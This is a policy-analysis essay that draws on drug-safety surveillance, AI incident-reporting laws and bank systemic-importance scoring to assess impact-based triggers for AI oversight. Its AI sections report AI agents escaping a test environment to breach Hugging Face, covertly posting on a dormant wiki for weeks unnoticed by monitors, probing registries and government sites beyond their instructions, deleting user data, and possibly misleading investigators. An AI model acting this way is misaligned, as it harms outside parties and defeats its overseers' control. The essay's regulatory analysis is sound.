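The best-known estimate of unreported side effects comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which compared the number of side effects found in studies that looked intensively for them with the number reported. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. In studies of particular drugs and serious reactions,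 the median was still 85 percent.

Regulators cannot correct for under-reporting by simply multiplying the number of reports, because estimates of the share of cases that go unreported vary too much. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. 100 reports would represent about 560 cases at the low end of that range and 5,000 at the high end.

Even serious reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* states that Canada had 674 cases over six years, but its monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of them. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single centre, 71.6 percent of cases were reported. A regulator that compared raw numbers of reports might mistake better reporting for more dangerous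 drugs.

Newer research has not produced a reliable general correction for under-reporting. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* treats its extent as unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5 to 10 percent of reactions reach the databases. It attributes the increase in reports to EudraVigilance mainly to new legal requirements, which brought in more non-serious cases from patients and others who are not health professionals. The number of reports can therefore rise even if medicines become no more dangerous.

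Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, tried to measure under-reporting for two kinds of eye drops. They compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively followed patients. This method can correct the reporting rate for one product, but only after someone has run the active study. Training may help more generally. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite their earlier review, which found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

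### Active surveillance and sequential tests

In active surveillance, investigators search the medical records of a known group of people for a particular harm, whether or not anyone suspected the drug of causing it. Kaiser's researchers did this for RotaShield by checking hospital diagnoses and records of every barium enema, a procedure used to find the blockage, in children under one. They could calculate rates because they knew how many infants had received the vaccine. The estimated risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times as high as otherwise, but only three of the 9,802 vaccinated infants had the blockage, so the confidence interval was wide, from 0.7 to 50.

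Investigators want to check the records often to find problems early, but frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, repeated independently every week for a year, would have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one. Weekly checks of accumulating records reuse earlier data, so the real figure is lower but still far above 5 percent. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period at 5 percent.

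One such method, often used for vaccines, is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. It compares the number of cases observed so far, c, with the number expected if the vaccine is harmless, μ. Whenever c is greater than μ, investigators calculate:

LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

A higher log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is stronger evidence of excess risk. If investigators plan to stop monitoring when the expected number of cases reaches ten, the threshold for raising an alarm is an LLR of about 3.5. Suppose they expect two cases by the eighth week. Six observed cases give an LLR of 2.6, which is too low, while seven give 3.8, which is enough. A single test in the eighth week would have needed only six cases, so checking every week requires one additional case in this example.

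With enough patients, the method can also detect a modest increase in a common harm. If investigators expect 200 heart attacks, about 245 would raise an alarm, even with a slightly higher threshold for the longer monitoring period. They would still have to check whether the people taking the drug were older or smoked more than the comparison group.

Sequential testing is the drug safety method closest to a numerical impact trigger, because investigators set the quantity to measure, the threshold and the rate of false alarms in advance. An alarm still leads only to an investigation. Investigators must also choose the harm beforehand and know how often it normally occurs, so they still need spontaneous reports to discover unexpected harms.

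### Monitoring comes after approval

Kweder called drug monitoring "a complement to the pre-market safety reviews". Graham recounted how Congress created those reviews after earlier disasters. In 1938, after a medicine made with antifreeze had killed about 100 children, Congress required companies to test drugs on animals and submit safety information before approval. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas, it required more safety testing and substantial evidence that drugs work.

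Approval also makes later reports easier to interpret. CDC examined the reports on RotaShield early because the trials had raised concern about bowel obstruction, and it could compare the reports with a known background rate and an estimate of the doses given. If a legislature adopted incident reporting for AI without testing before release, officials would have to interpret the reports without trial evidence, and the public would face harms that a trial might have caught.

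## Incident reports as a trigger for AI oversight

A trigger based on recorded harm works only if someone records the harm. Drug regulators run their own databases, but journalists have produced most of the public record for AI, and laws requiring companies to report incidents are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose systems. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

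### Two databases built on press reports

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in 2020, collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending a news article. Editors decide whether to accept it and whether it should be added to an existing entry.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor. Its software searches the news for events involving AI and labels each one an incident, if harm has occurred, or a hazard, if harm plausibly could occur. The software also summarises each event and briefly explains the label.

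Neither database has a reporting deadline, and an entry places no duty on anyone. Both are useful for noticing kinds of harm that nobody was looking for, but much less useful for counting incidents, because the total depends on what journalists cover and how editors or software group the articles.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The monitor has at least three entries on the episode. The first, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* followed a week later and adds four more victims. The entry of 19 August, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, is mainly about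 the company's response. Each entry has some new information, but a trigger that counted entries would have counted the same episode three times.

The monitor's count can also be too low. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* is one entry about a released model that destroyed the data of users around the world, and it would still be one entry with ten times as many victims.

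### Legal duties to report

The AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for companies that market high-risk AI systems and one for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quote, an incident is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
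- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company without hurting anyone, the developer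 would probably have to report it only if it fitted this last description. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, follows California's definition closely.

| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | The company investigates and corrects the fault, and the authority must take appropriate measures within 7 days |
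| AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Follow-up reports, and possibly requests for information or an evaluation |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police | Official review, and an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
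| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Review by DIGIT, which also enforces the law |

The duty for high-risk systems has the strictest requirements after a report. The deadline starts once the company establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The company may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that would spoil the evidence.

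This duty covers little so far. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed until December 2027 the rules that determine which uses are high-risk. The duty for general-purpose models is already in force. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing to file one.

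Under these laws, a single incident report may start an inquiry, but no number of reports moves a company into a stricter tier of rules. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. To find those patterns, officials have to compare the reports with usage figures, which the Act does not require companies to send.

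### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American road safety officials have more experience with this kind of reporting than any AI regulator. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had a specified outcome, such as an inflated airbag or a trip to hospital.

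A company therefore does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash. This makes the American order easier to apply than the AI Act, under which a company that sees no causal link does not have to report.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for companies to report a serious crash from one day to five. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a towed car, and minor crashes of self-driving cars with no more than $1,000 of property damage. The change reduced paperwork, but a drop in reports after June 2025 does not necessarily mean a drop in crashes. Any trigger based on the old report counts would have needed a new threshold.

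In roughly the first ten months, manufacturers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than its rivals. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that another manufacturer might have missed. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare manufacturers, because they are not adjusted for the number of cars or the miles they drive.

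The reports have still led to action. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after 22 reports, some filed under the order, of cars that had hit objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles or had apparently disobeyed traffic controls. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles, having already corrected it. Waymo had recorded 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers by the end of 2024, none of which injured anyone.

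NHTSA was worried that the cars were hitting clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid. Sixteen unrelated scrapes in a fleet of that size would have meant much less. No rule required the agency to act when the number reached 22.

### A trigger of six incidents per quarter

Suppose a legislature wants something more automatic. A regulator expects two incidents per quarter from a certain AI service, and stricter duties apply if it receives reports of six or more. If incidents occur independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k reports when the expected number is λ:

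P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Adding up the chances for six, seven, eight and so on gives the following results.

| Situation | Expected reports | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1.7% |
| Use doubles, and the service is as safe as before | 4 | 21% |
| Use triples, and the service is as safe as before | 6 | 55% |
| The true rate of harm triples, and use is unchanged | 6 | 55% |
| The true rate triples, but half of all incidents go unreported | 3 | 8% |

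A false alarm in 1.7 percent of quarters is about one every fifteen years for one service. A regulator that applied the same rule to twenty such services would have more than one false alarm a year.

The two rows with a 55 percent chance show a bigger problem, which is that the trigger can't distinguish a service that has become three times as dangerous from one that has three times as many users. This matters in practice because use of AI has grown very fast. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. Over about the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 300 million. The database covers all kinds of AI, so dividing its incidents by ChatGPT's users would not give a valid incident rate, but the growth in incidents alone is not evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous to use.

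The regulator can correct for this by measuring exposure and adjusting the threshold. If use triples, it should expect six incidents a quarter, and raising the threshold to twelve keeps false alarms at about 2 percent. The larger service is also easier to monitor. If its true rate of harm tripled, the expected number of incidents would rise to 18, and the trigger would be met in about 95 percent of quarters, compared with 55 percent before use grew. Tripling the old threshold to 18 would make the trigger needlessly slow.

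Miles driven are a sensible measure of exposure for cars. The choice is less obvious for AI, because counting users gives someone who asks for a recipe the same weight as someone whose agent works overnight in a company's database. The number of tasks, or the hours an agent spends with access to outside systems, would track risk more closely, but only the AI companies have those figures.

Under-reporting reduces the chance of a true alarm from 55 to 8 percent. At that rate, the trigger would take almost three years, on average, to respond to a service that had become three times as dangerous. This calculation assumes that the regulator expected two incidents based on the true number. If it relied on past reports instead, and half of all incidents had always gone unreported, two reports would correspond to four incidents. Tripling those to twelve would produce six reports, and the chance of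 an alarm would return to 55 percent.

Steady under-reporting is therefore less harmful to a trigger than a change in the reporting rate. If a publicity campaign persuaded everyone to report, the number of reports would double and the chance of a false alarm would rise to 21 percent, even though the service had not changed.

The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, which is often untrue of software. A faulty update can reach every user on the same day. Suppose each fault causes exactly three incidents, and the average is still two incidents per quarter. Six incidents then require only two faults, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 1.7 to about 14 percent. The regulator could count faults instead, but it would first have to investigate which incidents had the same cause.

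### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were few, serious and unlike most earlier cases. They happened mostly during the companies' own testing and research, so customers could not have reported them.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another | Spring | Outside researchers, before OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
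| OpenAI agents allegedly probed RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers, on 11 September |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face on 16 July, and OpenAI five days later |
| An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations | Summer | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous agent but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). For five days, Hugging Face could have filed an incident report but could not have named the developer, so a trigger that counts incidents per company could not have counted this one against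 OpenAI.

The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything the public knows about the episode comes from the company responsible for it. Outsiders knew more about the wiki case. The agents had been active for two months and written about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that none of the monitoring in place caught them. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident.

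OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but had not filed a formal report on RubyGems by 18 September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. On the wiki case, The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

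The law gives it some room to do so. Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that it was neither the kind of security breach nor the kind of serious harm for which the code of practice sets deadlines. A count restricted to serious harm would leave out the takeover, which may still be the more useful warning because it showed that agents could act for weeks on a system outside the company before anyone intervened.

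The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test, according to MLex (2026). One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was already on sale in Europe, but the one mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this breach but that similar incidents in future may not require a report.

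On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. It came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Less than a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no public information on how OpenAI reported serious incidents.

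A law that triggers oversight after a set number of incidents has to specify whether it counts formal reports or disclosures, and whether it goes by the date of the event or the date of disclosure. With a threshold of six, a regulator that counted OpenAI's formal reports to the EU between July and September would have had only one or two, depending on which account of the wiki case is right. A regulator that counted disclosures would have reached six on 16 September from OpenAI's own publication alone. A regulator that counted by the date of the event would have had to move some of those six, and the wiki case, back to the spring.

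### Requests for information and pauses in training

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission first used them later in August to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, after further revelations about OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

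By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The regulator was thus still asking for the number of incidents, the most basic figure an incident trigger needs.

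In early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI acted sooner. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). That pause lasted two weeks. In September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, it paused training for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI later gave the dates of this second pause as 20 September to 1 October. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose persistence in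 completing tasks it had not yet balanced against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The pauses worked somewhat like an impact trigger, because observed incidents led to a restriction on further development. But OpenAI decided which incidents were bad enough, how much work to stop and when to start again. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume in September "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider could not have checked whether the company had met that condition. A legal version would need a written rule for when a pause ends, and probably someone other than the developer to apply it.

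### Proposals for independent measurement

Business professors Burcu Esmer and N. Bugra Ozel argue in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that American politicians focus too much on how fast AI should develop. They want a standardised and independently verified system for tracking harm from AI. If every company used the same definition of harm and the same measure of exposure, a regulator could at least compare two services.

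Verifying incident reports is harder than standardising them. An auditor can check a report against the company's logs fairly easily. But the incidents that matter most are the ones nobody reported, and to find those the auditor has to search logs in which nobody has noticed anything wrong. In the wiki case, outsiders found the evidence on a public website, which they could not have done if the agents had used a private system.

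New York's law requires developers of the largest models to report incidents, but these developers cannot see most use of their open models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore proposes collecting reports from the whole supply chain, including businesses that build and run AI agents. The paper says that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for such agents by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse passed four million users within weeks of its release in September.

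This proposal is sensible, and the Hugging Face case supports it, because the victim detected the breach before the developer said anything. However, the developer, the business running the agent and the victim would all report the same event. Officials would have to match these reports, as drug regulators match duplicate reports about one patient, so each report would need to include the model and the time of the event.

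Matias and Zhang also want standards for analysing incidents, less burdensome ways to report them, and rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If this is right, investigators should not rely on a model's account of what it did, and companies should keep logs that the model cannot edit.

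Handling incident reports takes staff. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build its own capacity to verify what developers declare. The unit responsible for enforcing the EU AI Act is starting with 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California faces a similar task. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose evidence and empowers officials to check it, and lists how to sort incident reports among the choices the state must make early.

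### What carries over from drug safety

Drug regulators require less evidence to investigate a product than to restrict it, and this approach would suit AI incidents well. It would be reasonable to assign an investigator after six reports, even if two turned out to be duplicates and a third described a problem the model didn't cause. But six reports would be a poor reason to suspend a service automatically.

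For some harms, a regulator should not wait for six reports. Heart attacks have a high background rate, but cases of AI models breaking out of a test and attacking another company do not, so one credible report is enough to justify an investigation. Waiting for more reports would only have delayed the response to the Hugging Face incident.

The background rate matters again for common harms. Some people who talk to a chatbot will kill themselves, lose money to fraud or follow bad medical advice, and some of them would have done so without it. A service with 200 million users will have many such cases whatever its effect. As with RotaShield, officials would have to compare users with similar people who do not use the service, which would require access to usage records.

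AI incident reporting lacks two features of drug reporting. The doctor who reports a side effect usually does not work for the manufacturer, whereas an AI developer often holds the only detailed record of what its model did. Medicines also stay the same, while the model behind a chatbot may change between reports. Unless each report names the model version, officials cannot tell whether several reports describe one fault or faults the developer has already fixed.

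## How finance designates systemically important institutions

An incident trigger applies only after harm has occurred. Bank supervisors also regulate by impact, but they look at the harm a bank would cause if it failed. A bank that is unlikely to fail can still face stricter rules if its collapse would leave other banks unpaid and cut off credit to businesses that had never dealt with it.

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees minimum rules for banks. *Global systemically important banks*, its international standard for supervising such banks, measures the impact a bank's failure would have, but not how likely the failure is. The distinction comes from lending, where lenders separate the amount they would lose if a borrower defaulted from the likelihood of default.

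Supervisors use a bank's current size and connections as a proxy for the damage its failure could cause. They can measure both while the bank is healthy, so they do not need a record of past failures. This approach is attractive for AI, where the worst incidents may be too rare to provide such a record.

### Scoring a global bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, named the first group of global systemically important banks in November 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). It publishes a new list every November. The candidates for the list are the world's 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and a few that national supervisors add.

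The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent, which together contain 13 indicators:

- size, measured by the bank's total exposures
- activity across borders, measured by foreign claims and liabilities
- interconnectedness, which covers dealings with other financial firms and the securities the bank has issued
- substitutability, which covers services that customers might struggle to replace, such as payments and the safekeeping of assets
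- complexity, which covers privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale

For each indicator, officials divide the bank's amount by the sample total and multiply by 10,000 to get its share in basis points, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets a score of 300. They average the indicator scores in each category, with slightly uneven weights for substitutability, and then average the five category scores.

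The example below simplifies the method by using one indicator per category. The bank is invented, but the sample totals are the real end-2024 figures from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

| Category and indicator | Invented bank (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: total exposures | 2,800 | 112,282 | 249 |
| Cross-border: foreign claims | 800 | 26,525 | 302 |
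| Interconnectedness: claims on financial firms | 200 | 11,305 | 177 |
| Substitutability: assets in custody | 20,000 | 227,864 | 878, capped at 500 |
| Complexity: private derivatives | 16,000 | 715,872 | 224 |

Score = (249 + 302 + 177 + 500 + 224) / 5 ≈ 290

A bank that scores at least 130 goes on the list. Its score determines its bucket, and the bucket determines how much extra capital it must have, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. This capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The invented bank's score of 290 puts it in bucket 2, so it would need an extra €15 billion if it had €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets.

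Without the cap on substitutability, the bank would score 366 and need €20 billion. The Committee added the cap after finding that this category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting more than intended. Even a formula with published weights can therefore depend on officials' view of which banks should score highly.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
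|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The FSB published the 2026 list on 25 November. JP Morgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, and only two of the 29 banks changed buckets, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved up to a surcharge of 2 percent and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1 percent. MUFG's case shows that the scheme has a working exit rule, since a bank that becomes less important gets relief through the next annual calculation without petitioning anyone.

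The Committee keeps bucket 5 empty to show every bank that further growth would raise its capital requirement. As soon as a bank's score moves it into bucket 5, the Committee will add a new bucket above it. The steps between buckets also give banks a reason to stay just below a boundary, and some reduce their scores at year-end.

### What a relative score measures

The Committee fixed the cut-off and the buckets at the end of 2012 and has not had to raise them as banking has grown. Between 2013 and 2024 the sample's total exposures rose from about €66 trillion to €112 trillion, but a bank whose exposures grew at the same rate kept the same size score. By contrast, legislators have to keep revising a fixed compute threshold as the industry grows.

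However, the score cannot show whether the whole sector has become more dangerous. If every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change. An AI score based on market share would have the same problem. If all the leading companies gave their agents access to ten times as many bank accounts, each company's share would stay the same while the possible damage grew.

The cut-off also depends on sample size. The banks' scores add up to 10,000 if we ignore the cap, so with exactly 75 banks the average would be 133. A cut-off of 130 therefore selects banks of about average importance or more among the world's largest. With ten AI providers, the average would be 1,000, and nearly all of them would exceed 130. A legislature could copy the method but would need to set its own threshold.

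Supervisors may override the formula, although the Committee expects them to do so rarely. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. This makes it harder for governments to favour their own banks or burden foreign ones. An international scheme for AI would need a similar rule, since most of the largest developers are in two countries.

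Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their 13 indicators, and the Committee publishes the totals, so outsiders can recalculate a bank's score. No AI company publishes comparable figures on how many businesses depend on its models.

The process is slow. The surcharges from the 2025 list, which used data from the end of 2024, take effect on 1 January 2027 (S&P Global, 2025). A two-year wait matters little for a large bank, whose business seldom changes much in that time, but it would matter a great deal for an AI service that grew as fast as ChatGPT's search feature.

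### MetLife and the American council

The United States also designates financial companies that are not banks, such as insurers, but it decides each case separately instead of calculating a score. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gave this power to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs. The council can designate a company only if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, find that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it.

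In 2013 and 2014 the council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's finance arm. None of them is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

MetLife challenged its designation in court, and a federal judge overturned it in March 2016. The council had assessed how much damage MetLife's distress would do but not how likely that distress was, and the Basel score has the same limit. The judge held that the council's own guidance required it to consider how vulnerable MetLife was, and that the council had not properly estimated the losses to other firms. She also faulted it for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. The council appealed but dropped the appeal after Donald Trump became president.

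The judge's demand was reasonable in principle, because the value of supervising an insurer depends on how likely it is to fail. Suppose its failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and stricter supervision would halve the chance of that happening in any year. Supervision is worth $500 million a year if the chance is now 0.2 percent, but only $50 million, which may be less than it costs, if the chance is 0.02 percent. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a company that has never failed. A trigger based on potential impact is useful mainly because it spares regulators from having to estimate that probability, and the MetLife ruling required them to estimate it again.

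Amazon had less success challenging the user threshold in the Digital Services Act. The EU's General Court upheld the threshold without requiring evidence that Amazon's shop was likely to cause harm. American and European courts apply different law, so the comparison is loose. Still, a threshold that legislators set in a statute seems easier to defend than an official's finding about one company, because the official must justify each step of the reasoning.

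### A power that the council has stopped using

The council's approach has since changed with each administration. Its 2012 guidance focused on individual companies. Critics objected that a designated firm would bear extra costs while its rivals sold the same products without them. In 2019 the council decided to look first at risky activities across the market, and to designate a company only if that approach failed and the benefits justified the costs. In 2023 it dropped those conditions.

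In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose bringing them back. It would again estimate how likely a company was to get into distress. It would also define a threat more strictly, as the potential for "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy." The 2023 version required only substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity. Before starting an in-depth review, the council would identify steps the company or its regulators could take, and expect them to deal with the risk within 180 days.

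Insurers and asset managers welcomed a plan that would make designation "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). Three advocacy groups opposed it in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, arguing that it would make risky firms harder to designate. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) does not appear to have adopted the plan by the end of September. At its September 29 meeting, it voted on its budget and the minutes of its July meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

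The final wording may make little practical difference. The council has designated no company in more than a decade, under either party's guidance, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a council of inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators, reports that the designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. Officials said they had selected no company to review. The inspectors listed the missed meetings as a matter of concern because the committee's charter required them, but they found no problem with the council's efforts to carry out its legal duty, since other committees monitor risks. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only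 when a company is under in-depth review.

A purely discretionary power can lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it. The Basel score avoids this problem because supervisors must calculate it every year, and a bank that reaches 130 goes on the list unless someone makes an exceptional case against it. The power in Annex XIII of the AI Act could lapse in the same way, because the European Commission may designate a model for its impact but has no duty to review the market on a fixed schedule.

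### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a difficult case for any trigger based on size. Dodd-Frank originally applied stricter standards to every American bank with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. It chose fairly light rules for most of them.

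The bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, as technology start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Its last annual accounts showed $209 billion in assets, well under the new threshold and four times the old one.

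The bank would not have qualified under the global score either. It was not in the Basel sample. Its assets were about €196 billion, compared with total exposures of €102,639 billion for the sample at the end of 2022, so it would have scored about 19 on size, a seventh of the cut-off.

Two days after the closure, the government nevertheless treated the failure as systemic. American law normally requires the deposit insurer to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which would have left deposits above $250,000 at risk. The Treasury Secretary, with the support of the boards of the insurer and the Federal Reserve, used an emergency exception to protect every depositor. Officials feared that customers of similar banks would otherwise withdraw their money. They made the same decision about Signature Bank, which had about half the assets.

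The bank's importance came partly from factors that its total assets did not reflect. Its customers knew one another, banked online and mostly had deposits above the insured limit, so they could all withdraw their money at once. Other banks had similar losses on bonds, so its failure raised doubts about them too. A trigger based on size will miss a small firm whose problems many others share.

The 2018 law was at most part of the reason the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been short of easily sold assets by December 2022, which would have exposed the problem sooner. But the review also found 31 open warnings from the bank's supervisors, who had been slow to enforce them. Stricter rules might have given the supervisors firmer grounds to act, or might only have led to more warnings without faster enforcement.

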